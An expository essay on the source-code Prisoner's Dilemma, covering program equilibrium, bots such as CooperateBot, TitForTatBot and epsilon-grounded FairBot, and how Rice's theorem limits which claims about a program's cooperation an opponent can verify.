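# What a program can verifiably claim about its opponents in a source-code Prisoner's Dilemma

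## A Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other

In the source-code Prisoner's Dilemma, two authors each submit a computer program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a single move, cooperate or defect. The authors' payoffs depend on both moves. Suppose one author announces, "My program cooperates with anyone who cooperates with it." Can the other author's program check this from the source code before it moves? The check matters because a program that cooperates in response to a false announcement may earn its author the worst payoff in the game. Statements like this about how a program plays are *claims*, and they differ greatly in what it takes for an opponent to check them from the source code.

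Several people arrived at this game separately. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same main result and added a note about McAfee's paper just before printing. Howard credits the underlying idea to the game theorist Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with their own code numbers written on their foreheads. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) introduced the definition of equilibrium now in use.

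### The game and its payoffs

The payoffs below are from Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the ordinary version of the game, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices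 from which neither player gains by changing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defection requires only that each player know their own payoffs.

It does need one thing, though: Column's move has to stay where it is while Row compares 4 with 3.

### Submitting programs instead of moves

Submitting a program instead of a move makes no difference if the programs cannot see each other. In an example from Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a program that runs in a circle ten times and then cooperates is only a slow way of cooperating. But when each program gets the other's text, an author who swaps one program for another also changes what the opponent reads, and may therefore change the opponent's move. Tennenholtz traces this possibility back to John von Neumann's observation that a computer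 program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

A program in this game is thus a function from texts to moves. We write p(q) for the move that program p outputs when its input is the source code of q. A match between p and q produces the moves p(q) and q(p). The simplest programs ignore their input: CooperateBot always outputs C, for cooperate, and DefectBot always outputs D. When they meet, CooperateBot's author gets 0 and DefectBot's author gets 4. Other programs use their input, and the rules allow even those that nobody has a reason to submit, such as Oesterheld's example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's text is an "a" and otherwise defects.

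A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither author would gain by submitting a different one. In symbols, let u(x, y) be the payoff to an author whose program plays x while the opponent plays y. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if no program p′ gives

u(p′(q), q(p′)) > u(p(q), q(p)),

and if the same holds with the two authors' roles exchanged. The replacement p′ occurs twice on the left-hand side. Its second occurrence, inside q(p′), has no counterpart in the ordinary game, and it is the reason the dominance argument no longer goes through.

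Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since any replacement still faces defection and gets at most 1. Two CooperateBots do not, because either author could switch to DefectBot and get 4 instead of 3. CliqueBot cooperates only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. Two copies of it form an equilibrium in which both authors get 3, because a replacement with any other text faces defection. So cooperation can be stable when programs read each other. It remains an open question how much one program can establish about another beyond whether their source code is identical.

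### Halting and decidability

Howard points out that a program that runs its opponent to find out what it will do may never finish. One such program runs its opponent on the program's own text and copies the resulting move. It outputs D against DefectBot, but against a copy of itself it runs the copy, which runs the original, and so on without end, so it never outputs a move.

Part of the trouble is that a verbal description of conditional play can match no outcome or two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one player's strategy is "do the same as the other" and the second player's is "do the opposite", so no pair of moves satisfies both. If both players imitate the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and nothing selects between them. An actual pair of deterministic programs has at most one outcome, and sometimes has none.

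A *halting program* is one that gives an answer on every input. CooperateBot is a halting program; the copying program above is not. Writers on the game deal with the problem in different ways:

- Tennenholtz uses a small programming language without loops, in which every program halts.
- Howard suggests a limit on running time or on the number of steps.
- Oesterheld allows a rule that treats a program that never answers as having defected.
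- Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, admit only sets of programs in which every member halts against every other.

A referee with a clock can enforce Howard's limit. Oesterheld's default move defines the payoffs in theory, but a referee can't always apply it, because no referee can always tell in finite time whether a program that has not yet output a move will ever do so.

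That last limitation is an instance of undecidability. A set of programs is *decidable* if some halting program correctly answers, for every input, whether it belongs to the set. The set of programs whose fifth character is an "a" is decidable, because a program can check that character and answer. If the language is general-purpose, the set of programs that eventually produce a move when given DefectBot's text is undecidable. Running a program on that text and waiting for a move confirms every case in which the answer is yes, but the wait never ends when the answer is no.

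### Text and behaviour

A *textual class* is a set of programs defined by how their source code is written, such as the programs whose fifth character is "a". A *behavioural class* is a set of programs defined only by their outputs, so two programs with the same outputs are either both in it or both outside it. For example, the programs that cooperate with DefectBot form a behavioural class. It includes CooperateBot and a program that runs a loop ten times before cooperating, because the loop changes the source code but not the outputs.

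Program authors care about how an opponent behaves, because payoffs depend on moves, but its text is easier to test. Judging behaviour from text can be a mistake. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which several entries checked the opponent's code for a particular word. The winning program, as he remembers it, contained such words and defected anyway.

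### Proofs about programs

A program can also reason about its opponent's text instead of running it or searching it for words. To do this, it needs a *proof system*, which consists of fixed axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic works here because a fixed code can represent any text as a number, so "p outputs C on input q" becomes a statement about numbers, whatever language p is written in.

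Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, distinguish checking a proof from searching for one. Checking means confirming that each step of a finished text follows the rules, and it always ends. Searching, in their simplest version, means generating every string of characters up to some length in alphabetical order and checking each one. The greatest length the program will try is its *proof limit* k. This limit ensures that the search ends too, though it may end without finding a proof. Their example is the statement that DefectBot defects. Ten characters are too few to write a proof of it, but a billion, or about 200 thousand pages, are more than enough in any reasonable proof language. The statement is true whichever limit the program uses, so a failed search doesn't settle whether it is true.

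A proof can be trusted only if the proof system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements. A system that proved "DefectBot cooperates" would be unsound, and a program that cooperated because of that proof would get 0. Duclaux and colleagues assume throughout that their system is sound. Under this assumption, FairBot, the program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

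### How a program can refer to its own text

Many claims mention the program they are about, as in "anyone who cooperates with *it*". To act on such a description, a program needs access to its own source code. It at first seems that a program cannot contain its own source code, because a text that included a complete quotation of itself would have to be longer than itself.

The *recursion theorem*, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, removes the obstacle: a program can use its own source code in its computation. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, states it in this form. For every computable function f of two arguments there is a program e such that, on every input x,

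e(x) = f(e, x),

where the equation also counts as true if neither side gives an answer. In practice an author may write a program as though its own text came in as an extra input, and the theorem supplies an ordinary program that does the same thing without the extra input. Let f(s, x) be "C if x is the same text as s, and D otherwise". The program e that the theorem supplies is then CliqueBot.

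Howard demonstrates the trick with a 37-line BASIC program. Lines 10 to 180 are instructions, lines 190 to 360 store a copy of each instruction after the word DATA, and line 370 ends the program. The program goes through the stored copies twice and compares each line it builds with the corresponding line of the opponent's text. On the first pass it puts a line number in front of each copy, which reproduces lines 10 to 180. On the second it puts a line number and the word DATA in front, which reproduces lines 190 to 360. The program therefore needs to store only half of its own text. Many papers instead give each program its own source code as a second input, and Oesterheld notes that the same results follow either way.

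### Every program, or one program

Being able to decide a property for every program is different from being able to prove it for one program, and much of what a program can check in this game depends on that difference.

The proof that CooperateBot always cooperates is short, because its only instruction is to output C. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes that Peano Arithmetic proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, for any X. But no halting program can correctly sort all programs into those that always cooperate and those that do not. By Rice's theorem, the only decidable behavioural classes are the empty class and the class of all programs.

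The two results are compatible. Undecidability rules out a single method that answers correctly on every input, but it does not imply that any particular program's behavior is unprovable. For a single program p, the question of whether p always cooperates is trivially decidable, because it has one right answer and some program prints that answer, whether or not anybody knows which answer it is. The useful questions about a single program are whether the proof system contains a proof and whether the opponent can find or receive it.

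An author who wants others to rely on a claim about a program can choose a program for which the claim has a short proof, and does not have to deal with every possible program. A cautious opponent can refuse to rely on any claim it has not proved. If its proof system is sound, it will never accept a false claim, but it will reject some programs that always cooperate and whose source code makes this hard to prove.

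### Three kinds of claim

Claims also differ in how many opponents they cover. In the table p is the program that the claim is about.

| The claim concerns | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One match | p(q) = C, for one named q | "It cooperates with DefectBot" |
| All opponents | p(q) = C, for every q | "It always cooperates" |
| A class K of opponents | p(q) = C exactly when q is in K | "It cooperates with exactly the programs that have an 'a' in fifth place" |

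A *one-match claim* is a claim about what a program p does against one named opponent. If p halts on that opponent's text, running p shows whether the claim is true, and Duclaux and colleagues point out that a completed run is a concrete proof of what the program does. Checking the claim becomes difficult again when the named opponent is the checker, since p may be running the checker at the same time.

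One run can refute a claim about all opponents, such as "p always cooperates", but no finite number of runs can confirm it, because there are infinitely many possible opponents. Duclaux and colleagues work with a finite set of programs, so trying every opponent would in principle be enough. Without such a restriction, confirming the claim requires an argument about p's text, like the one for CooperateBot.

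A claim about a class of opponents has two parts, one about the members of the class and one about all other opponents. If the class is textual, as in the table, p's code can contain the membership test, and a reader can verify that the code acts on the result. A behavioural class is harder for p to handle, because p has to respond correctly to what its opponents do, however they are written.

The announcement that one author made at the start, "My program cooperates with anyone who cooperates with it", is a claim about a class, but it is only half of the usual promise. It means that if q(p) = C, then p(q) = C. CooperateBot satisfies this, and an opponent can easily prove that it does. The proof doesn't help CooperateBot's author, because the best reply to CooperateBot is to defect and collect 4. The other half, "my program cooperates *only* with those who cooperate with it", means that the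 program is unexploitable, and DefectBot satisfies it by never cooperating. An author who hopes for 3 and wants protection against 0 would like to promise both, so that the program cooperates with exactly those who cooperate with it. The class in this claim is behavioural, and its definition refers to p, since whether an opponent belongs to it depends on how that opponent treats p.

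## Claims about a program's own moves: always cooperating and Tit For Tat

The easiest claim to check is "I always cooperate", if the author has written the program simply. The claim isn't about any particular opponent, and you can prove it without knowing anything about opponents.

### Proving "I always cooperate"

The claim for CooperateBot follows from its run on an arbitrary text X. The program starts, carries out its only instruction, outputs C and stops. No step reads X, so the run is the same for every text, and CooperateBot(X) = C for every X. The length of this proof doesn't depend on the length of the opponent's source code.

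More complicated programs need longer proofs. If a program counts to ten before it cooperates, the record of the run gets ten more lines. If it reads the fifth character of X and then cooperates either way, the proof has two cases. A third program might count the characters in X and defect only if the total is an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It halts on every X, because there are only finitely many pairs of primes to try. It always cooperates if and only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture. To prove "I always cooperate" to an opponent, this program would therefore have to supply a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

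CooperateBot can easily prove that it always cooperates, but opponents learn from the proof only that they can safely defect. Duclaux and colleagues worked out every match in a library of eight programs, and three of them exploit CooperateBot. One is DefectBot, which doesn't look at its opponent. Another, DBot, first runs its opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates there. CooperateBot does, so this check leads DBot to defect against it.

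CooperateBot can still do well in some populations. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population they drew at random from this library ended in full cooperation, and in most of them CooperateBot survived alongside FairBot, but its survival depended on the other programs present. If DefectBot or DBot enters a population made up only of CooperateBots, it earns more than they do and spreads.

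### Tit For Tat over many rounds

A program that answers defection with defection gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. The best-known example is *Tit For Tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds and see each other's earlier moves. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in Robert Axelrod's two computer tournaments around 1980, and it won both.

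A program for Tit For Tat needs one variable, here called *last*:

1. Set *last* to C.
2. In each round, output *last*, wait for the opponent's move, and store that move in *last*.

The claim "I play Tit For Tat" covers infinitely many possible games, but induction over the rounds proves it. Let P(t) be the statement that, at the start of round t, *last* holds C if t = 1 and the opponent's move from round t − 1 otherwise. The first instruction sets *last* to C, so P(1) is true. If P(t) is true, then P(t + 1) is also true, because the program stores the opponent's round t move in *last* during that round. P(t) therefore holds for every t. Since the program outputs *last* in every round, it plays Tit For Tat.

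The proof uses only the opponent's sequence of Cs and Ds, which could have come from a program, a person or a coin. Tit For Tat doesn't predict anything, so a reader can check the claim without working out what any opponent would do. The proof assumes only that somebody reports the moves correctly.

This claim is worth much more to its maker than CooperateBot's. Over n rounds, Tit For Tat cooperates once at the start and then once for each time the opponent cooperated in rounds 1 to n − 1. It therefore cooperates one more time than its opponent if the opponent defects in round n, and equally often otherwise. With the payoffs used here, a player falls 4 points behind for each extra time it cooperates. So Tit For Tat finishes at most 4 points behind, however long the game lasts, whereas CooperateBot finishes 4n points behind an opponent that always defects.

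Tit For Tat is vulnerable at the end of the game. Defecting against it raises the opponent's payoff by 1 in the current round and lowers it by 3 in the next, so the opponent benefits only when there is no next round. In a one-round game, the first round is also the last. Tit For Tat then cooperates with no earlier move to copy, which makes it the same program as CooperateBot.

### A test match in place of the previous round

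A one-round version of Tit For Tat needs a move to copy. It could copy the move the opponent makes in some other match, which a program with access to the opponent's source code can find by running it.

Duclaux and colleagues' TitForTatBot uses a match against CooperateBot. It cooperates exactly if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot:

TitForTatBot(X) = X(CooperateBot).

This holds for every X that halts against CooperateBot, and the proof is again short because the equation restates the code. Two TitForTatBots cooperate after a few steps. Each runs the other against CooperateBot, which means running CooperateBot against itself.

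The trouble is that the claim concerns the wrong match. An opponent can behave well towards CooperateBot and badly towards TitForTatBot. In the same library, OBot does this. It cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. When the two meet:

- TitForTatBot runs OBot against CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so OBot cooperates in this test, and TitForTatBot therefore cooperates.
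- OBot runs TitForTatBot against DefectBot. DefectBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects in this test, and OBot therefore defects.

TitForTatBot's author gets 0 and OBot's author gets 4. The test can also make TitForTatBot defect against a program that would have cooperated with it. For example, DBot would have cooperated with TitForTatBot, but TitForTatBot defects because DBot defects against CooperateBot.

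*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a 2026 forum post, describes the same program under the name TitForTatBot and exploits it with a simpler trick. The exploiting program runs its opponent on an empty input. CooperateBot ignores its input and outputs C, which the exploiting program copies. TitForTatBot crashes because it has nothing to run, and the exploiting program then defects. Patching this trick wouldn't help, since an opponent reads the source code of whatever it is playing and can always tell a test against CooperateBot from the real match.

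The post's second program inspects the opponent's source code, edits it so that every simulation of the match between them returns C, and cooperates only if the edited code has no way left to defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other because neither contains a simulation for the edit to replace, so the analysis can't determine what the other will do.

### Running the opponent on the program's own text

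The test match and the real match are the same if the program runs its opponent against itself. Howard's copying program does so:

Copier(X) = X(Copier).

An opponent now reads the same text in the test as in the match. If it is a deterministic program that halts, it makes the same move in both, so its author gets 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that this would work well if the authors submitted in turn. The first could submit the copier, and the second would then score higher by submitting a program that cooperates.

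When two copiers play each other, neither ever moves. Suppose a run of the copier on its own text ended after n steps. That run would contain a complete run of the copier on its own text, which would have to end in fewer than n steps. But the inner run is the same computation, so it would also take exactly n steps, a contradiction.

A time limit ends the run, but the program then needs a move to play when time runs out. If that move is D, two copiers defect against each other. If it is C, an opponent can stall until the limit passes and then defect.

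### ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress with a random choice. The program, ε-grounded FairBot, has two instructions, where ε is a small positive number:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent on this program's text and output the same move.

Oesterheld compares the program to Tit For Tat. Cooperating outright corresponds to Tit For Tat's cooperation in the first round, and copying the result of running the opponent corresponds to copying the opponent's last move.

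**Halting.** When two copies meet, each run either stops at once, with probability ε, or starts exactly one further run. The probability of at least n further runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The innermost run cooperates outright, and every run above it copies that move, so both programs cooperate. The average number of runs, including the first, is 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20, and the chance of more than 100 runs is about 0.6 percent.

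An endless chain is still possible. Oesterheld models the random choice by giving the program an infinite string of random bits as an extra input. For ε = 1/16, the program cooperates outright if the first four bits are all 0. With some strings, this never happens at any level, but the total probability of those strings is 0.

**The conditional claim.** Suppose that the opponent halts with probability 1 and cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot with probability q. Then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability

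ε + (1 − ε)q.

The first term comes from the first instruction. The second instruction applies with probability 1 − ε, and the run then returns C with probability q.

**Payoffs.** In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 1 for defecting plus 3 if the other player cooperates. This reproduces all four cells of the payoff table; a player who defects against a cooperator, for instance, gets 1 + 3 = 4. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

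(1 − q) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)q] = 1 + 3ε + q(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, the factor 2 − 3ε is positive and the opponent's payoff rises with q, so the opponent's best reply is to cooperate with certainty, which earns 3. At ε = 2/3 every q earns 3, and above 2/3 defecting is better because the program cooperates so often anyway. Two ε-grounded FairBots thus form a program equilibrium if each has an ε between 0 and 2/3, even if the two values differ.

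For ε = 0.05 the numbers are:

| Opponent cooperates with probability q | ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability | Opponent's payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 2.075 | 1.975 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

ε-grounded FairBot is not unexploitable in the strict sense, since it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. The damage is small. Subtracting one payoff from the other gives a gap of 4ε(1 − q), which is never more than 4ε, or 0.2 in the table. Tit For Tat has the same weakness: it ends up to 4 points behind over the whole game, and if the game stops after each round with probability ε, it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. Oesterheld proves that this holds in general, so that a program built from a repeated-game strategy in this way is as exploitable as the strategy.

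### Why an opponent can check this claim

The claim "I cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)q" covers every opponent that halts against the program, but its proof takes only a few lines. The proof has two cases, depending on whether the random bits trigger the first instruction, and the result in each case follows directly from the code. As with Tit For Tat, the proof contains no analysis of the opponent, because the program runs the opponent and passes on the result without classifying the opponent as cooperative or uncooperative.

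The claim depends on two conditions. The first is that the opponent halts. Against an opponent that runs for ever, ε-grounded FairBot also runs for ever, except with probability ε.

The other is that the claim is about probabilities. If the opponent decides by tossing a coin, the test run and the real match use different tosses, so the opponent may cooperate in ε-grounded FairBot's test run and defect in the match, or the reverse. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, the two programs' moves differ in half of all matches, whatever the value of ε. The payoff calculation still holds, because each author's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own program's move and another that depends on the opponent's.

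A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but slower. Filan objects that two copies with a very small ε simulate each other for a long time to reach a result that was predictable from the start. Oesterheld replies that a good compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the intermediate runs. Real time limits are a more serious problem. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an opponent that simulates for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. This opponent can cooperate, but it defects against ε-grounded FairBot whenever the chain of runs takes too long.

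ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot and so gets 3 where it could have had 4. Oesterheld isn't sure that this is a fault, because what looks like CooperateBot may be part of a larger plan. Suppose that an author picks at random from a list of programs. CooperateBot is first, TitForTatBot is second, the third cooperates with those who cooperate with TitForTatBot, and so on. If the author picks CooperateBot with probability ε and TitForTatBot with probability ε(1 − ε), an opponent that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 with probability ε and loses 3 with probability ε(1 − ε). Defecting pays only if ε is above 2/3, the same limit as before. An opponent that expects most CooperateBots to be somebody's mistake should defect against them all the same.

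ε-grounded FairBot gets along with programs built on other principles too: Oesterheld showed that it and FairBot, which searches for proofs, cooperate with each other.

### What simulation can and cannot sustain

Mutual cooperation is one of many outcomes that program equilibria can support. Tennenholtz proved that programs which compare texts can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least their *minimax* payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can secure when all the others try to keep it low. Game theorists call such a result a *folk theorem*. In this Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1. One program could therefore cooperate 60 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, for payoffs of 3.4 and 1.8. Both programs would do better than under mutual defection.

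Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* how much of this is available to programs that only run each other. ε-grounded FairBot is a poor starting point for games with three players. If ε = 0.05, each run starts two more with probability 0.95, or 1.9 on average, so the number of runs tends to grow. The probability that the process ever stops is ε/(1 − ε), or about 5 percent.

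Their solution is to make all the runs stop together. Each program receives an infinite sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, it moves at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each of these runs starts closer to the first number below ε, and none can go past it. The results form a history of imaginary rounds, and the program can apply any repeated-game strategy to that history, including strategies that look back further than one round. Without reusing results, the number of runs still grows very quickly, but many of them are identical, so the average running time is finite if the program stores and reuses their results.

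How well this works depends on where the random numbers come from. If all the programs receive the same sequence, they all simulate the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case: the programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach, even by coordinating their moves, provided each player gets strictly more than the minimax payoff.

If each program has only a private sequence, it has to feed its own numbers to the programs it runs, so the histories differ. One program's history may include a defection by a third player, which the program then starts to punish, while another's contains only cooperation.

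Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect and nobody hires a lawyer, the first two defectors in a fixed order get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing. If at least two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does. A pirate who is the only one to hire a lawyer loses a gold piece if the others cooperate, but the lawyer changes nothing if somebody defects. Two pirates can hold the third to 9 by hiring lawyers, so the folk theorem for shared randomness covers the outcome where everyone gets 10.

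With private randomness, universal cooperation is not an equilibrium. The first pirate's program can defect with probability 3/4, using the random number just after the first one below ε to decide. Another pirate's program that runs it supplies its own random sequence, and removing numbers from the front of that sequence never changes the deciding number. The first pirate's program therefore defects in every imaginary round or in none, and the probability that it defects in any is at most 3/4. Whether one pirate notices is also independent of whether the other does, and of whether the first pirate really defects. If those who notice hire lawyers, the first pirate gets 10.75 on average, and if they defect, about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 the first pirate gets from universal cooperation.

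The same failure affects any programs that use their opponents' texts only by running them, unless they punish an opponent's move by never halting. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain with private randomness.

This problem does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for private randomness in such games. The programs can punish at different times without harm, because each punishment lowers the defector's payoff by the same amount whatever the others are doing. The outcome with payoffs of 3.4 and 1.8 is therefore possible even without a shared source of random numbers.

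A last example shows that the unconditional claim can be useful. One player has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to a second player. If sent, the money doubles to 6 dollars, and the second player either keeps it all or returns 4. Cooper and colleagues' programs with private randomness can't sustain sending and returning if both follow the scheme of imaginary rounds, but a simpler pair can. The second player submits a program that always returns 4 dollars. The first player's program runs it twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return 4 dollars.

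One test run would be too few. A program that kept everything with probability g would earn its author (1 − g)(2 + 4g) on average, which is 2.25 when g is 1/4 and 2 when g is 0. With two test runs, the average is (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is never more than 2. The second author's best choice is then the honest program, and the claim "I always return the money" earns that author 2 dollars instead of nothing.

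## Rice's theorem and claims about which opponents a program cooperates with

CooperateBot, Tit For Tat and ε-grounded FairBot have short proofs because none of them has to sort its opponents. An author who promises to cooperate with some opponents and not others needs a program that can tell the two groups apart from their source code. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, implies that this is almost never possible if the groups differ only in behaviour.

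### Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice's theorem states that a behavioural class K is undecidable if it contains at least one program and leaves out at least one. Running for ever counts as behaviour here, so two programs have the same outputs only if they run for ever against the same opponents.

The proof starts from the halting problem. Suppose a halting program H could correctly answer, for every program x, whether x halts on its own text. Then a program Z could run H on its input x, loop forever if the answer is "yes", and output C if the answer is "no". Given its own text, Z halts exactly if H answers that it doesn't, so H is wrong about Z, and no such H exists. Therefore no halting program can correctly answer, for every program M that takes no input, whether M halts, because "run x on x" is such a program for any fixed x.

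Now let SilentBot be a player that runs for ever against everyone, and suppose that SilentBot is outside K. Choose any player G in K. For each program M, an author can write a player Delay(M):

1. Run M.
2. If M stops, run G on the opponent's text and output G's move.

If M stops, Delay(M) goes on to do whatever G does, so it belongs to K. If M never stops, Delay(M) never reaches the second instruction, so it behaves like SilentBot and is outside K. A halting program that decided K would therefore solve the halting problem, because we could find out whether M stops by giving that program the text of Delay(M), without running Delay(M). If SilentBot is in K, the same argument applies to the class of programs outside K, and a program that decides either class also decides the other.

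For example, let K be the class of programs that cooperate with DefectBot, and let G be CooperateBot. Delay(M) runs M and cooperates if M halts, so anyone who can tell whether Delay(M) cooperates with DefectBot can tell whether M halts.

A second proof, which does not use SilentBot, shows that the difficulty is not limited to programs that never answer. Suppose that a halting program decides K, and let G be in K and B outside it. By the recursion theorem, an author can write a player that applies the decision program to its own text, plays like B if the answer is "in K", and plays like G if the answer is "not in K", so either answer is wrong. If G and B always halt, this player does too, so the decision program makes mistakes even about programs that always halt.

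### The opponents that a halting program cooperates with

Let P be any program that halts on every input. The set of opponents that P cooperates with is decidable, because we can run P on an opponent's text and see which move P makes. By Rice's theorem, a behavioural class is decidable only if it is empty or contains every program, so P can't cooperate with exactly the members of any other behavioural class.

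Every halting program P misjudges infinitely many opponents. If P misjudged only finitely many, an author could add their texts to P as a list of exceptions, and the corrected program would decide the class, which Rice's theorem rules out.

This obstacle does not arise for decidable classes. Nakayama proves that for any decidable relation between two programs, there is a program x that cooperates with y exactly when the relation holds between x and y. The proof uses the recursion theorem as for CliqueBot, but replaces "is the same text as" with the chosen relation. The claim "I cooperate with exactly these opponents" can therefore be true of a halting program if and only if those opponents form a decidable class.

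If a program always halts, and cooperates with some opponents but defects against others, the set of opponents it cooperates with is decidable and so, by Rice's theorem, isn't behavioural. The program must therefore cooperate with one opponent and defect against another whose outputs are identical. Programs that run their opponents treat two programs alike if the two act alike, which Cooper and colleagues count as an advantage. They can do so because they don't halt on every text. TitForTatBot, for instance, runs forever if its opponent does so against CooperateBot. If its author limited the test match to 1,000 steps and made it defect when time ran out, it would always halt, but it would cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against a version of CooperateBot that counts to 1,000 first.

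### Those who cooperate with me, and those who play as I do

For any fixed P, the claim "I cooperate with exactly those who cooperate with me" refers to the class of all programs q for which q(P) = C. Membership in this class depends only on how q behaves, and the class includes CooperateBot but not DefectBot. Rice's theorem therefore applies, so no halting program P satisfies the claim.

CliqueBot defects against a version of itself with one redundant instruction added, although the two programs do the same thing in every match. A program could instead cooperate with the programs that play the same way it does. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, calls two programs fellows if they compute the same function, and considers a program that would cooperate with exactly its fellows. The class of its fellows includes the program itself but not every program,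 so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

Nakayama adds that the class isn't even *recursively enumerable*, meaning that no procedure eventually answers "yes" for every fellow and never for any other program. Two programs are fellows only if they agree on infinitely many opponents, and no finite number of comparisons can establish that. This makes "I cooperate with exactly my fellows" harder to satisfy than "I cooperate with exactly those who cooperate with me". The set of opponents that a program cooperates with is always recursively enumerable, since one can run the program on all texts in parallel and list those that get a C. So no program cooperates with exactly its fellows, even if it may run for ever against the rest. Nakayama's kin-recognising program instead cooperates with a decidable part of the class.

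### The contrary program

For "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates with me", a single opponent is enough to show the problem. Let P be a halting program. By the recursion theorem, there is a *contrary program* N that does the following:

1. Run P on N's own text.
2. Output the opposite of P's move.

N always halts because P does. When P and N meet, they make opposite moves, so P either cooperates with an opponent that defects against it or defects against one that cooperates with it. Both outcomes violate the claim.

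N is a counterexample, but few authors would want to submit it. Against CooperateBot, the contrary program defects and earns 4. But CliqueBot defects against its contrary program because their texts differ. FairBot(k) also defects against its contrary program, because the two moves must be opposite and FairBot(k) is unexploitable. In both cases the contrary program cooperates and its author gets 0.

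N doesn't read its input, so it makes the same move against everyone and behaves exactly like either CooperateBot or DefectBot. P therefore goes wrong on an opponent with very simple behaviour, and the difficulty lies only in how N computes its move.

Banning programs that run forever doesn't help, because N halts. N has P's text built in for this reason. A single program could contradict every halting opponent by running whichever opponent it meets on the program's own text and doing the opposite. But that program would never answer when it played its own copy, so the ban would exclude it.

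The ban does exclude a program that satisfies the claim. Howard's copying program, defined by Copier(X) = X(Copier), makes the same move as every halting opponent. If it meets its own contrary program, each runs the other and neither ever moves. Oesterheld allows a rule that counts a program that never answers as having defected. Under that rule, the copier satisfies the claim against every opponent, because either both programs output the same move or neither answers and both count as defecting. Satisfying the claim does little to help the copier's author against another copier, because that match also counts as mutual defection.

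### Opponents with no more time than the program they contradict

The contrary program, N, needs more steps than P, because it runs P to completion and then reverses the result. The argument can fail if N isn't allowed those extra steps. Suppose the rules stop every opponent after 1,000 steps and count it as defecting if it hasn't moved, but allow P a million steps. P can then run its opponent on P's own text for 1,000 steps and copy the result, or defect if there is none, which makes the claim true. N runs out of time before it finishes running P, so it counts as defecting, and P defects too. This can't make the claim true for both players' programs, because each would need a longer limit than the other.

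For programs that search for proofs, Duclaux and colleagues found an opponent that contradicts a program without needing a higher proof limit than the program has. This opponent is the program's *transpose*, made by exchanging C and D everywhere in the source code, including in the statements the program tries to prove. For example, the transpose of CooperateBot is DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a program and its transpose always make opposite moves against each other.

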